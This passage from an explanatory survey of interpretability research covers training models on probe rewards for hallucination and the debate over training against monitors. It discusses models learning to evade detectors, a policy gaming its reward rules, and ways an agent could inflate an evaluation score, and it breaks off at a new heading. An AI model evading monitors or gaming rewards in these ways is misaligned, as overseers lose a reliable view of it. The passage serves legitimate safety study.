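The researchers also use the improved test as a target, running a beam search for the ranking of words that scores highest on it. Beam search builds a ranking step by step, keeping several of the best partial rankings as it goes. This is safer than optimising against the old test, where a search could score well by finding the masks that confuse the model most. The search could still favour unusual combinations of masks that happen to change the model's output a lot. To check for this, one could add a made-up word to some of the training reviews and make it alone determine their labels. Masking that word should then change the prediction more than masking any other, and a ranking found by the search should put it first.

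## Rewarding a model for what its internal features show

Some kinds of good behaviour take a lot of work to check from the outside, so developers may also want to reward a model for what a probe reads in its activations, such as whether a claim the model has just written is true. As with the deception probe described at the start, training on the probe may make it unreliable for checking the finished model.

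In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, tried this on hallucinations, which are false claims in otherwise fluent answers. They used probe scores as the reward in reinforcement learning on Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open 12-billion-parameter model from Google.

### From a doubtful claim to a reward

Training required grading nearly 12 million attempted repairs, too many to check by web search, so Prasad and colleagues trained probes to imitate a checker. Gemma answered about 21,000 factual questions, four times each. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked out the checkable claims and looked them up on the web. The average answer contained 65 claims. Gemini found 42 supported and 15 unsupported, and could not settle the rest. Gemma then tried to repair the unsupported claims, and Gemini graded the attempts. Only 15% of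 the attempted corrections succeeded, compared with 69% of the retractions, presumably because withdrawing a false claim is easier than supplying the truth.

With these labels, the team trained four probes on Gemma's activations. The full procedure works like this:

1. A localisation probe goes through an answer and marks where each claim begins and ends.
2. A classification probe estimates the probability that each claim is false, and flags the claim if the estimate is at least 0.7.
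3. The model in training, called the policy, receives the flagged claim and writes a short intervention that maintains, corrects or retracts it.
4. A frozen copy of the original Gemma processes the intervention. A correction probe or a retraction probe reads the copy's activations and estimates the probability that the intervention dealt with the error properly.
5. Reinforcement learning compares 32 interventions on the same claim and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

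In one answer, the model credited Babe Ruth with 12 World Series titles, and its intervention changed the number to seven.

Because the copy is frozen, the policy can affect its reward only through the words it writes, not by changing how it represents those words internally.

The copy also judges the form of each intervention. An unreadable or badly formatted one gets −0.2. An intervention gets 0 if it is vague, mentions the correction exercise itself, or maintains the claim. For the rest, let p be the probe's estimate that the intervention succeeded:

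correction: reward = p, kept between 0.1 and 0.95

retraction: reward = 0.65 × (p − λ), with p − λ kept in the same range

A correction that fails a stricter test of detail can't earn more than 0.65. The penalty λ discourages the policy from retracting everything. It starts at zero, rises when retractions make up more than 40% of the usable interventions, and falls when they make up less. With λ = 0.1, a retraction that the probe rates at 0.9 earns 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52, less than a correction rated at 0.6 would.

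Gemini graded the interventions at several points in training. The table averages the results over three random seeds. The middle columns give shares of the false claims that the probes caught, and the last column gives the share of wrongly flagged claims that the policy kept.

| Training step | Corrected | Retracted | True claims left standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 13% | 37% |
| 60 | 3% | 50% | 5% |
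| 96 | 10% | 21% | under 1% |
| 180 | 12% | 32% | under 1% |
| 300 | 13% | 43% | under 1% |
| 360 | 17% | 36% | under 1% |

Within 60 steps, the policy had learned to retract, which was the easy way to earn reward. By step 96, proper retractions had fallen by more than half, probably because λ had reduced the reward they earned. The policy then slowly learned to correct as well.

The last column shows a side effect of the reward rules. Maintaining a claim earns 0, while any clear and specific correction or retraction earns some reward, even if the probe rates it as worthless. The policy therefore learned never to maintain a flagged claim, even a true one, though the original Gemma had maintained more than a third of the true flagged claims.

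### What the 58% counts

Prasad and colleagues report that their system makes Gemma 58% less likely to hallucinate than the original model without probes. The original model made 17.5 false claims per answer on 999 test questions, by Gemini's count. After training, the policy alone made 15.8, a reduction of 10%. The remaining reduction requires the probes to run while the model writes. Whenever they flag a claim, the system inserts an intervention into the answer and the model continues from there. For the 58% figure, the policy also drafts 32 interventions for each flagged claim. The system selects the most common action among the drafts, then uses the draft with that action that the reward probe scores highest.

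Under these conditions, the model wrote 9.6 false claims per answer. Successful interventions removed 3.1 of them, but the system also changed or withdrew 0.9 true claims, which the team counts as new errors. That leaves 7.4 errors (9.6 − 3.1 + 0.9), 58% fewer than 17.5. A repaired claim counts as removed even though it stays in the text, followed by the correction.

| System | Reduction in hallucinations |
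|---|---|
| Original model with probes and inserted interventions | 31% |
| Trained policy alone | 10% |
| Trained policy, interventions recorded but not inserted | 31% |
| Trained policy, interventions inserted | 57% |
| The same, choosing from 32 interventions | 58% |

The original model achieves 31% with the same detection probes, so training accounts for about 26 points of the total. Much of the rest comes from the insertions, because a model makes fewer false claims after reading its own correction. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* web page, a summary for general readers, suggests that an early correction stops later claims from building on the error. Part of the effect also comes from the model making fewer claims overall, since answers with insertions contained about 59 claims, compared with 64 in the original model's answers.

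Insertions can also disrupt an answer. Asked about a real legal case, *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the policy wrongly retracted its claim that the case existed, then kept discussing the case and withdrawing what it had written. Prasad and colleagues saw such breakdowns in about 3% of answers. But scores on ten standard benchmarks stayed about the same, except for a two-point drop on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

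One weakness is that Gemini both labelled the claims used to train the probes and graded the final system. If it tends to reject some kind of true claim, the probes can learn to reject it too, and the policy earns credit for withdrawing such claims. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 examples by hand but don't give a rate of agreement. A better test would be to have people grade a sample of the final answers without knowing which system produced them.

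The team estimates that using Gemini to provide the reward for the first 300 steps would have cost $344,064, about 90 times the $3,818 cost of using the probes. The estimate leaves out the cost of labelling data for the probes. For that labelling, Gemini checked about five million claims twice, in batches of ten, and graded about 660,000 interventions. At the team's price of $35 per thousand search requests, this comes to roughly $58,000. With labelling included, a single training run would be five to six times cheaper with probes. The saving grows if developers can reuse the probes.

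No independent group appears to have replicated the result. Goodfire has a commercial interest in it, and the company's web page for the paper advertises Silico, its platform for training models with interpretability tools. Wehner and Fritz (2025), who work outside Goodfire, proposed two ways of training on probes in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, using supervised fine-tuning and preference learning. Their task and methods differ too much for this to count as a replication.

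### Whether the probes still worked afterwards

Goodfire says its most surprising result is that the detection probes still worked after training. The probes were trained on the original Gemma's activations, but when run on the trained policy's activations, they caught 61% of its false claims, compared with 62% for the original model. However, the reward never depended on whether these probes flagged a claim. The result shows that 360 steps of training did not change Gemma's activations enough to break the probes, but it is little evidence of whether a probe keeps working when the model is rewarded based on that probe's output.

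The reward probes are the better test, and they also remained reliable. Prasad and colleagues used them to choose among 32 interventions from the trained policy, once on the original model's activations and once on the policy's own. The system properly handled about 55% of the false claims it had caught both times. Training had evidently not changed the policy's internal representations in a way that disrupted the probes' rankings.

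The policy could still have learned to write interventions that the probes overrate whichever model processes them. Gemini's grades are evidence against this being the main explanation, because the share of claims graded as properly handled rose from 17% to 52% over training. However, selecting interventions with the probes seems to help less after training. Using them to choose among 32 interventions raised the share from 17% to 31% for the original model, but only from 52% to 55% for the trained policy. The policy may already have learned most of what it could from the probes, or the probes may rank its more polished interventions less reliably. Comparing the probes' scores with Gemini's grades throughout training, as researchers do to plot overoptimisation curves, would help distinguish these explanations.

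The probes capture information that Gemma doesn't use when it judges itself in words. When used to choose among 256 interventions from the original model, the probes reached 34%, while Gemma's own ratings on a scale of 1 to 10 reached 22%. In an earlier version of the project, the team trained a policy on such ratings, and it hallucinated more.

Prasad and colleagues conclude that, in this case, learning the desired behaviour was easier than evading the probe, though they accept that further optimisation might change this. They don't report a comparison run in which the reward probe read the policy's own activations, so it's unclear whether the frozen copy protected the probe or the task gave the policy no incentive to evade it.

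### A reward that rose without helping

*When Internal Feedback Goodharts* (2026) reports a failure in a simulated robot experiment. The experiment used Octo-Base, a policy that produces short sequences of movements. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find features in Octo's activations that tracked the task and its phases, and in a small pilot some of these features were associated with success. They then generated several candidate sequences at each point and executed the one whose features earned the highest reward.

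This raised the reward well above that of randomly chosen sequences, but the robot completed the task on only one of four seeds (starting conditions that fix the simulation's randomness). The unmodified Octo succeeded on all four, and a control that sampled movements using the researchers' own procedure succeeded on three.

Four seeds per method is a very small sample. If the two methods were equally reliable and had five successes between them in eight independent runs, those successes would split four to one, in either direction, about one time in seven. The unmodified policy had also succeeded on every seed in the comparison, so any alternative could only match it or do worse.

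The controls also suggest a narrower conclusion than the headline comparison. Choosing sequences at random and choosing them by random features each succeeded on one seed of four. The damage may therefore come from swapping movement sequences in and out, however they are chosen. The experiment offers some evidence that the autoencoder's reward failed to help, but hardly any that it did harm.

Octo's weights never changed, so it could not have failed by learning to hide information from the autoencoder. But a feature can accompany success without causing it. Favouring a feature that is active when the gripper is near an object, for instance, might produce movements that keep the gripper there without closing it. The probes for Gemma had a better basis because Prasad and colleagues trained them on hundreds of thousands of graded interventions, with success as the label.

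### The "most forbidden technique"

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objected to this whole family of methods in 2025. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), a post that defends some of them, quotes his argument. Mowshowitz holds that when developers use an interpretability technique to study how a model produces its output, they should train only on the output. They rely on the technique to learn that the model is misbehaving, so training on what it shows teaches the model to defeat it, and they lose sight of the model's reasoning where they most need to see it. He calls such training "the Most Forbidden Technique". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, made the same point in 2022: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

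In several experiments, models trained against a detector learned to evade it without changing the behaviour it was meant to catch. Researchers disagree about whether this happens whenever a model's internals are used in training, or only with some designs.

Goodfire wants to use models' internals much more widely. In *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, Thomas McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, compares present training to an open-loop control system, one that acts without measuring its effects as it goes. Developers train a model, evaluate it, adjust the data and try again. McGrath wants to close the loop by observing what each example would teach the model and then choosing what it learns. In his example, the model trains on a text in which sums are worked out in pirate language. A sparse autoencoder can split the resulting weight update into parts that concern arithmetic and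 parts that concern talking like a pirate, and developers might keep only the arithmetic.

He warns that deleting the pirate direction from the update fails because training still rewards pirate language, so the model learns to represent it another way. His principle is to avoid fighting gradient descent, and he believes other algorithms can make the selection without doing so. Critics reply that this is safe only if developers identify and understand every part of the update, because otherwise the pressure moves to the parts they missed.

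Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, defends the research without claiming that the methods are ready. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes him as saying that all training optimises some proxy for good behaviour, and that he sees no fundamental reason to accept proxies based on behaviour but forbid those based on internals. Internals might also reveal things that behaviour can't, such as whether a model acted well only because it knew someone was watching. He thinks how much damage the training does is an empirical question.

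### Whether gradients reach what the probe reads

Suppose a probe gives a score s to the activations h that a model with weights θ produces on some text. If developers put s directly into the loss, gradient descent follows

∂s/∂θ = ∂s/∂h × ∂h/∂θ

This derivative shows how to change the weights so that the *same text* gets a better score. Reinforcement learning normally uses a different update. For several texts y₁, y₂, … with rewards r₁, r₂, … and an average reward r̄, the update is proportional to

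Σ (rᵢ − r̄) × ∂ log P(yᵢ)/∂θ

where P(yᵢ) is the probability that the model writes text yᵢ. If four texts earn 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, the average is 0.4 and the multipliers are 0.5, 0.1, −0.3 and −0.3. The probe's score enters only through these numbers. The update makes the first text more likely, but contains no term for how to represent that text differently.

| Design | How training can raise the score |
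|---|---|
| Probe score in the loss | by changing the text or how the model represents it |
| Reinforcement learning, probe on the model in training | by changing the text, with changes in representation as a side effect |
| Reinforcement learning, probe on a frozen copy | by changing the text only |

Mowshowitz's argument is strongest for the design in the first row. McGrath agrees that if developers backpropagate through a probe, the model will learn to fool it. The argument is weaker for reinforcement learning on the model's own activations, but it still applies. If a change in representation happens to accompany texts that score well, training will reinforce that change along with the texts.

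If the probe runs on a frozen copy, it measures how that older model processes the output (X, in Mowshowitz's terms), not the method (M) by which the trained model produced it. The probe then works much like any other reward model and has the same main risk, that the policy finds texts the reward model overrates.

A frozen copy suits hallucination because the truth of a claim doesn't depend on what the writer was thinking, but it would suit deception much less well. Two models could write the same false sentence, one by mistake and one to mislead, and a frozen copy would have identical activations for both. The copy can respond to signs of deceit in the text, but it has no access to the writer's intention. Nanda hopes to learn whether a model acted for the right reasons, which requires reading the activations of the model being trained. Doing so gives up the safeguard that Goodfire relies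 on.

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who draws on neuroscience, accepts that Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz's argument applies to ordinary language models but thinks its most obvious form doesn't apply to the human brain (*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, 2026). People can feel distress just from believing that a distant friend is suffering, so something in the brain must read a belief and turn it into a reward. He suggests this works because the brain stores beliefs and desires separately and trains them on different signals. Beliefs improve by predicting what happens, while the reward changes only desires, so it can't directly rewrite the beliefs that produced it.

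Byrnes recognises that this removes only the direct route. If the system happens to find a bad plan that doesn't trigger the reading, the reward can still make it repeat that plan. The proposal also needs an architecture that language models don't have, since their weights aren't divided into beliefs and desires. Some researchers have suggested confining the reward's updates to whichever weights encode desires, but nobody knows whether such weights exist or could be created without making the model less capable.

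The Octo experiment passes this test because no gradients flowed anywhere, but its reward still failed to help. Although blocking gradients protects the tool from the model, it doesn't make the tool's score a good thing to maximise.

### Frozen and retrained probes

Nanda worries more about retraining a probe regularly during training, for example every 100 steps. With a frozen probe, the model at worst learns to get past that one probe, and developers can probably train a working replacement at the end. If they keep retraining the probe, each new version pushes the model to make its remaining readable representations unreadable, and the model may end up with nothing a probe can read. Nanda concedes, though, that retraining would probably make the method more effective.

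Mowshowitz's argument therefore applies less to training on one frozen probe, which may make only that probe and others that fail in the same way unreliable. Training on a continually refreshed probe could make probing in general unreliable, which is much closer to the loss he describes.

It also creates a difficulty for closed-loop training. Goodfire acknowledges that the meaning of a model's components can drift during training, so tools may become inaccurate unless developers update them. A frozen probe was enough for Prasad and colleagues because they trained for only 360 steps, with small updates and a penalty for moving away from a recent version of the model. Steering a model through a long training run would probably require retraining the tools, which is what worries Nanda. Byrnes's design would suffer less, in theory. The reward can't reshape the beliefs, so developers could retrain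 the reader as the beliefs change without teaching the beliefs to become unreadable.

Others think the damage depends mostly on what the tool captures. A model can change how it represents a superficial feature without losing any ability, but some features may be so central to its thinking that disguising them would make it less capable. A probe for a superficial feature will stop working when a model is trained on it, especially if the model has a strong incentive to keep the behaviour. On this view, anyone who wants to train on a probe should first explain why training would remove the misbehaviour before it changed how the model represents the feature.

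That demand is sensible but hard to meet. A probe's accuracy doesn't show how deep a feature goes, because a probe can read information that the model never uses. Removing the feature and measuring how much the model's other abilities decline would give some indication of its depth. The factuality features in Gemma may be fairly deep, since predicting text about the world requires tracking what is true. But the training also put little pressure on Gemma to disguise them, so it was not a severe test.

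The effect of rewarding an internal feature also depends on what else the training rewards. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* cites work by Kaufmann and colleagues on a model's chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning it writes out before answering. They predicted that rewarding properties of this reasoning would make it less useful for monitoring only if that reward conflicted with the one for the final answer. Their experiments supported the prediction that conflicting rewards have this effect. Goodfire's training did not reward the policy for hallucinating. A coding task that rewards passing tests while a probe penalises cheating does create a conflict, because a model that can't solve the problem honestly gets more reward by cheating undetected.

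Even then, the outcome can vary. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes an experiment in which FAR, an AI safety research group, used a lie detector on a model's activations to help label training data. The trained models lied less than 25% of the time when the detector caught more than about 80% of lies, or when a strong penalty kept the model close to its honest starting point. This is encouraging for moderate pressure with a good detector, but a lie rate near 25% would be far too high for most uses.

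### Keeping some tools out of training

Even a careful design may damage the tool it trains on, so much of the dispute is about what developers can still use to check the result. In reply to Nanda, the researcher Bronson Schoen argues that developers who train on behaviour can still examine the chain of thought, and those who train on the chain of thought can still examine the activations. If they train on the activations and the bad behaviour disappears, he argues, they have nothing further to examine. He also expects companies to assume that a useful method is safe until someone proves otherwise, which he considers the wrong burden of proof.

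Nanda replies that "internals" covers many tools, so if a linear probe stops working, a non-linear one may still work, as may an activation oracle (a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations). He adds that, apart from probes for misuse, interpretability has not yet proved important for checking models, so there is less to lose than critics suppose. That may be true now, but it's a weak reason to sacrifice tools that could become important later.

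Developers can benefit a lot from keeping some tools out of training and using them only to filter the trained models. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* includes an example from Matt MacDermott in which training produces an aligned model only 10% of the time. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones, but a model can easily learn to get around it. If developers train on the test, every model passes, and the chance that a model is aligned stays at 10%. If they train without it and discard any model that fails, then out of 100 models, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned ones pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned.

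The post tentatively concludes that developers should train on some proxies and reserve others for evaluation. Goodfire proposes a similar division. Tools used in training have to use little compute, so McGrath would use sparse autoencoders, transcoders and parameter decompositions there. Tests before release can take much longer, so they could use activation oracles and interpretability agents. Mowshowitz's stricter rule reserves every tool for testing. The two positions differ less if the reserved tools are independent of the ones used in training, because Mowshowitz's argument would then count against training on a particular T without ruling out all the others.

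Making a held-out check independent of the reward is hard, because different interpretability tools can share a weakness. McGrath notes that the most successful tools so far all make similar assumptions about how models represent information. A representation that violates those assumptions might escape both a sparse autoencoder and a linear probe. In Goodfire's experiment, the detection probes took no part in the reward, but they were only a weak held-out check because they read the same layers as the reward probes and were trained on labels from the same judge. A stronger check would use probes that read other layers and were trained on human labels.

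Byrnes's separation and Goodfire's frozen copy still need such a check. Each prevents one particular way that training could make a reading unreliable, and a held-out tool can reveal damage that happened in a way nobody thought to prevent. The check is also needed when a feature seems too deep to disguise, because that judgement may be wrong.

Developers also have to limit how often they act on the reserved tools. In MacDermott's example, each new model is an independent draw, so the 50% figure stays the same however many models they discard. If they instead study each failure and adjust the training until a model passes, they are optimising against the test by hand, and a pass becomes weaker evidence each time. They would then need another tool that they had not used in those adjustments.

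## Automating interpretability research with AI agents

McGrath would use interpretability agents to test models before release, which assumes that an agent can study a model and reach the right conclusions. Circuit research is a good test of this assumption because people have already done some of it by hand.

### Which steps software already does

People still usually choose which behaviour a study examines. Sharkey and colleagues criticise "streetlight interpretability", in which researchers pick behaviours that are easy to define and study. This makes circuit discovery look easier than it would be on an arbitrary behaviour, and it also makes an agent's results look better if the agent is given the same behaviours.

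The next step is to build a set of prompts. Language models are good at this, and some systems already use them for it. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes an agent that writes sets of prompts, links prompts with similar activations in a graph, and uses the graph to pick features worth explaining.

Finding the components that matter is the most automated step. ACDC, attribution and learned masks do it without a language model, but they return a list of heads and edges with no description of what each one does.

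Explaining those components is still mostly manual. Researchers guess what a head does, test the guess with an experiment, and revise it, often many times. Sharkey and colleagues note that papers usually omit this loop and present only the final description. Researchers first automated a simple version of the task by having language models describe a neuron from a fixed list of texts that activate it. Rott Shaham and colleagues went further in 2024 with MAIA (Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent), which designs its own experiments and uses the results to refine its hypotheses.

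The last steps are to test the finished explanation and write it up. Agents do both, but much less reliably.

Sharkey and colleagues support automating individual steps of the interpretability pipeline, but argue that automating the whole pipeline in its current form would not produce satisfactory explanations. Even an agent that carried out every step perfectly would still rely on the pipeline's flawed units and misleading average scores.

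### Agents on circuits with known answers

The most informative test of 2026 agents uses models whose workings the researchers already know. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) took 84 small transformers, each trained to follow a short known program for a task such as counting or sorting. They labelled the 163 circuit components by tracing each one back to the program.

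Their agent, HyVE, receives the circuit and five examples of inputs and outputs. It then works on one component at a time:

1. It plans an observation, writes code to inspect the component's attention or activations, and summarises the result.
2. It proposes a role for the component.
3. It plans an intervention, such as an ablation or a patch, writes the code and runs it.
4. It decides whether the result supports the proposed role. If not, it goes back to step 2 with the failed hypothesis added to its notes.

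After the last component, it gives each one a label from a list of five, writes a short description of its role, and states what the whole circuit does. Khan and colleagues ran HyVE on four language models:

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role labels | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of role descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
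| Correct account of the task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code runs without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The labels are easier to guess than they seem. The benchmark has 120 MLP layers and 43 attention heads, and the label counts split the same way. The 72 "mappers", 33 "combiners" and 15 "indicators" add up to 120, and the 32 "aggregators" and 11 "routers" add up to 43. If the labels follow component type, an agent that called every MLP layer a mapper and every attention head an aggregator would be right 64% of the time without running an experiment, which is only slightly below Qwen's 67%.

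An agent might also work out the task from the five examples without looking inside the model, so the role descriptions are the best evidence. Two language models mark each description as wrong, partly right or right, and Khan and colleagues keep the lower mark. People who marked a sample by hand largely agreed with these marks. The best agents get a little over half of the available credit by this measure.

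The stronger models usually based their first hypotheses on what they had observed. Most failures came later, from incomplete test plans, code that crashed, or hypotheses that the agent never resolved. GPT-5.4 planned the soundest tests, but nearly half of its code failed to run. The design is also weak because the agent evaluates its own work, so if it plans a test that a wrong hypothesis would also pass, nothing later in the loop corrects the mistake.

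Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, which was not built to implement a known program. Claude explained 8 of the 10 components correctly, while GPT-5.4 got 6 right and 3 partly right. These results are encouraging, but other researchers had already published an analysis of that circuit, which may have been in the models' training data.

### Six circuits that people had already explained

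Haklay, Prakash and colleagues studied that risk in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*. They built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from 2025, and asked it to explain the components of six published circuits. Two circuits were for indirect-object sentences, one in GPT-2 small and one in Pythia-160M. The other four were for year spans, acronyms, the colours of objects, and tracking which object is in which box. The circuits had between 8 and 64 components.

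The agent received 20 prompts and the name of one component, and could call four tools. One showed which tokens a head attends to, and another ran activation patching. The logit lens converted a component's output directly into next-token probabilities, skipping the later layers. The last tool listed the position of each token. In each round, the agent analysed the latest results, proposed several hypotheses and chose experiments to distinguish between them. After the agent had analysed all the components, Claude grouped them by function, using only the written descriptions.

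For example, the agent studied head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, one of the name movers. It noticed that the head attends to the person who is not giving anything. It proposed five explanations, including a rule about giving, a general rule about "the other person", and a preference for names early in the sentence. It then wrote sentences with other verbs, with three people, and with a company and a client instead of two people. It concluded that the head identifies the human recipient of an action and promotes that person's name.

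The agent made 6,382 tool calls in the study, an average of 14.2 per component. Haklay and colleagues compared it with a one-shot system. In that system, Claude received a fixed set of results from the same tools on ten prompts, with randomly chosen prompts for the patching, and wrote its explanation in a single pass. The two systems did about equally well. Both often came close to the published accounts, but neither matched them consistently.

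One reason may be that the agent's instructions already contained attention patterns and logit-lens results for ten prompts, which may be enough to identify the role of most heads. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando did find that repeated testing improved on one-shot explanations, but they studied individual neurons and features, and their agent used several scores to revise its explanations. If the same scores decided the final comparison, some of the gain would come from selecting explanations that scored well.

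According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, mechanistic tools such as activation oracles have not yet clearly improved interpretability agents, which can also work by prompting a model and reading its answers. It is therefore unclear whether agents with access to a model's internals will find what behavioural tests miss.

### Three ways to agree with an expert

An agent's score depends on how one measures agreement with the published account. Haklay and colleagues used three measures, which an invented example can illustrate. Suppose a paper describes heads A, B and C as name movers and heads D and E as induction heads, but an agent puts A and B in one group and C, D and E in another.

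For *component functionality accuracy*, a GPT-5 judge reads the agent's description of each component and picks the published group that best fits it. The score is the share of components for which the judge picks the right group.

*Cluster functionality accuracy* tests the description of each group. Suppose GPT-5 matches the first group's description to the name movers and the second's to the induction heads. Both heads in the first group are name movers, and two of the three in the second are induction heads, so the score is the average of 100% and 67%, or 83%.

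*Component assignment accuracy* is the share of components the agent puts in the correct group, when its groups are paired with the published ones to make that share as high as possible. The descriptions are not used. Here the accuracy is four out of five, or 80%.

A high score on any of these can be misleading, partly because the judge always has to pick one of the published descriptions, and a partly wrong explanation can still be closest to the right one. For example, the agent reported that the name mover head carries information about position, not about which name it is. That fits poorly with the published account, in which the head copies the name itself, but the judge would probably still choose "name mover" from the six options.

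An agent can also score well by guessing. In the published circuit for objects in boxes, 40 of the 64 heads fetch the object from the right box, so an agent that gave every head this description would score about 63% on component functionality. For year spans, the published account has two groups, one with all eight heads and the other with all four MLP layers, so sorting the components by type gives a perfect assignment score without any understanding of the circuit. The system also groups components separately for each token position, which reveals part of the answer because most published groups work at a single position.

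Even an honest investigation can lose points, because the published account it is scored against may be wrong. One paper calls head 6 in layer 2 of Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", but the agent's experiments did not consistently show this pattern. When Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary texts, it attended most strongly to the previous token only 42% of the time. They also used 500 prompts to test the 40 heads that supposedly fetch the object from the box. Of these heads, 28 attended most strongly to the correct object less than half of the time, and one did so only 2% of the time.

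The original label may still be at least partly right despite both results. A head may behave differently on ordinary text than on the sentences in the original study, and it can contribute to an answer without attending most to the right word. But an agent that reported these inconsistencies could score lower than one that repeated the label.

### Remembering the paper

An agent can also match the published account by recalling the paper from its training data. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude, with no tools or web access, what it knew about the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. It listed all 16 heads in five of the six published groups by layer and number, and gave their roles correctly. Its only mistake in those groups was to include two extra heads among those that detect a repeated name. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled much of the circuit.

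Claude could recite most of the published account, but this would have been easy to miss. While analysing the heads, it never mentioned recognising the task, and it usually described them in its own words. Neither system reproduced the published account perfectly.

To find out how far the systems relied on memory, the team corrupted the results of their experiments. For each tool they shuffled the true result at random and then mixed the two:

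(1 − α) × true result + α × shuffled result

With α = 0 the agent receives the real data, and with α = 1 it receives only noise. Both systems got much worse once α rose above 0.7, so they were using the experimental results. An agent reciting the paper would have done equally well at every setting.

Up to that point they lost very little accuracy. The agent may have filled the gaps from memory, but it may also still have been able to find the real pattern. Suppose a head puts 85% of its attention on the recipient's name and 5% on each of three other words, and the shuffle moves the 85% to one of those words. At α = 0.7, the recipient gets 29% and the wrong word gets 61%. This would mislead an agent that saw only one prompt, but if the shuffle picks a different word on each of ten prompts, the recipient is the only word that gets extra attention every time.

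The noise test therefore rules out pure recitation, but not a mixture of memory and evidence. A sharper test would give the agent one head's results labelled with another head's number. An agent relying on memory would describe the head whose number it sees, while one relying on the evidence would describe the head that produced the data.

Guessing is harder to rule out. When the team asked Claude about the circuit for objects in boxes, it said it didn't know the research, but then outlined an algorithm that broadly agreed with the published one. Anyone who understands transformers can see that such a task needs some heads to link objects to boxes and others to retrieve the right object. Because there are so few well-studied behaviours to choose from, an agent can match much of the published work with plausible guesses.

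Khan and colleagues built a benchmark that reduces the risk of memorisation, and they left out its two indirect-object tasks for this reason. Guessing still gives an advantage, as the role labels show.

### Swapping heads that should be interchangeable

Haklay and colleagues propose a measure that needs no published account. If two heads really do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change what the model does. They swap two parts of each pair of heads separately. The key and query weights (KQ) determine where a head attends, and the value and output weights (OV) determine what it writes. The distance between heads h₁ and h₂ is

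dist(h₁, h₂) = ½ (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's predictions before and after the swap. It is the average KL divergence of the two predictions from their midpoint. Unlike ordinary KL divergence, it has the same value whichever prediction comes first.

Suppose the model normally gives "John" a probability of 0.50, "Mary" 0.10 and everything else 0.40. After a KQ swap, the probabilities are 0.40, 0.20 and 0.40, which gives a JSD of about 0.011 and a square root of 0.11. After an OV swap, "John" and "Mary" exchange probabilities, which gives a JSD of about 0.146 and a square root of 0.38. The distance between the heads is the average of the two square roots, about 0.24. The team averages over 40 prompts.

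They then rate a grouping by its silhouette score. For each head, let a be the average distance to the other heads in its group, and b the average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. The head's score is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

which is close to 1 if the head is much more like its own group, and negative if it would fit better elsewhere. A head with a = 0.1 and b = 0.3 scores 0.67. The score for the grouping is the average over all heads.

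The last column of the table gives Kendall's τ, which shows whether groupings with better silhouette scores also agree more with the published groups. It is 1 if the two measures rank all the groupings in the same order and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

| Circuit | Random | Published | Agent, mean (best) | One-shot, mean (best) | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 (0.12) | −0.08 (0.21) | 0.74 |
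| Indirect object, Pythia | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 (0.15) | 0.00 (0.09) | 0.03 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 (0.30) | 0.00 (0.30) | 0.51 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 (0.05) | 0.02 (0.06) | 0.32 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 (−0.09) | −0.09 (−0.08) | 0.38 |

The published groups score well above random ones on all five circuits, so the measure detects some real structure. Its agreement with the experts varies a lot. If we ignore ties, a τ of 0.74 means the two measures order about 87% of pairs of groupings the same way. For a τ of 0.32 the share is about 66%, and for Pythia it is close to the 50% expected by chance. It's also a little circular to test the measure against expert groupings, since we need the measure because experts can be wrong.

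Haklay and colleagues present the measure as a proof of concept and suggest using it to choose the most coherent grouping from several runs, which is already a mild form of optimisation. On acronyms, the best of fifteen groupings scored 0.30, almost twice the score of the published one. It may be a better grouping, but with only eight heads and fifteen attempts, the higher score could also be due to chance.

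An agent *rewarded* on this score would have easier ways to raise it. By the usual convention, a head in a group of its own scores zero. An agent could pair the two most similar of the 64 heads in the box circuit and put each of the other 62 in its own group. The score would be slightly above zero, which is better than either system achieved in any run. At most 5 of the 64 heads would agree with the published groups, but checking this requires the expert account that the measure was supposed to replace.

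If the agent could choose which heads or prompts to include, it could favour cases where the heads have little effect on the output. Swapping two idle heads barely changes the output, so they look interchangeable even if they have nothing in common. Backup heads could also hide the effect of a swap. Haklay and colleagues prevent this selection by fixing the heads and prompts in advance.

Another loophole is harder to close because the score doesn't depend on the descriptions. An agent with access to the swap distances could group the heads by distance alone, get an excellent score and then make up a function for each group. Preventing this would require combining the measure with a test of what the descriptions predict.

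### Agents that check other agents

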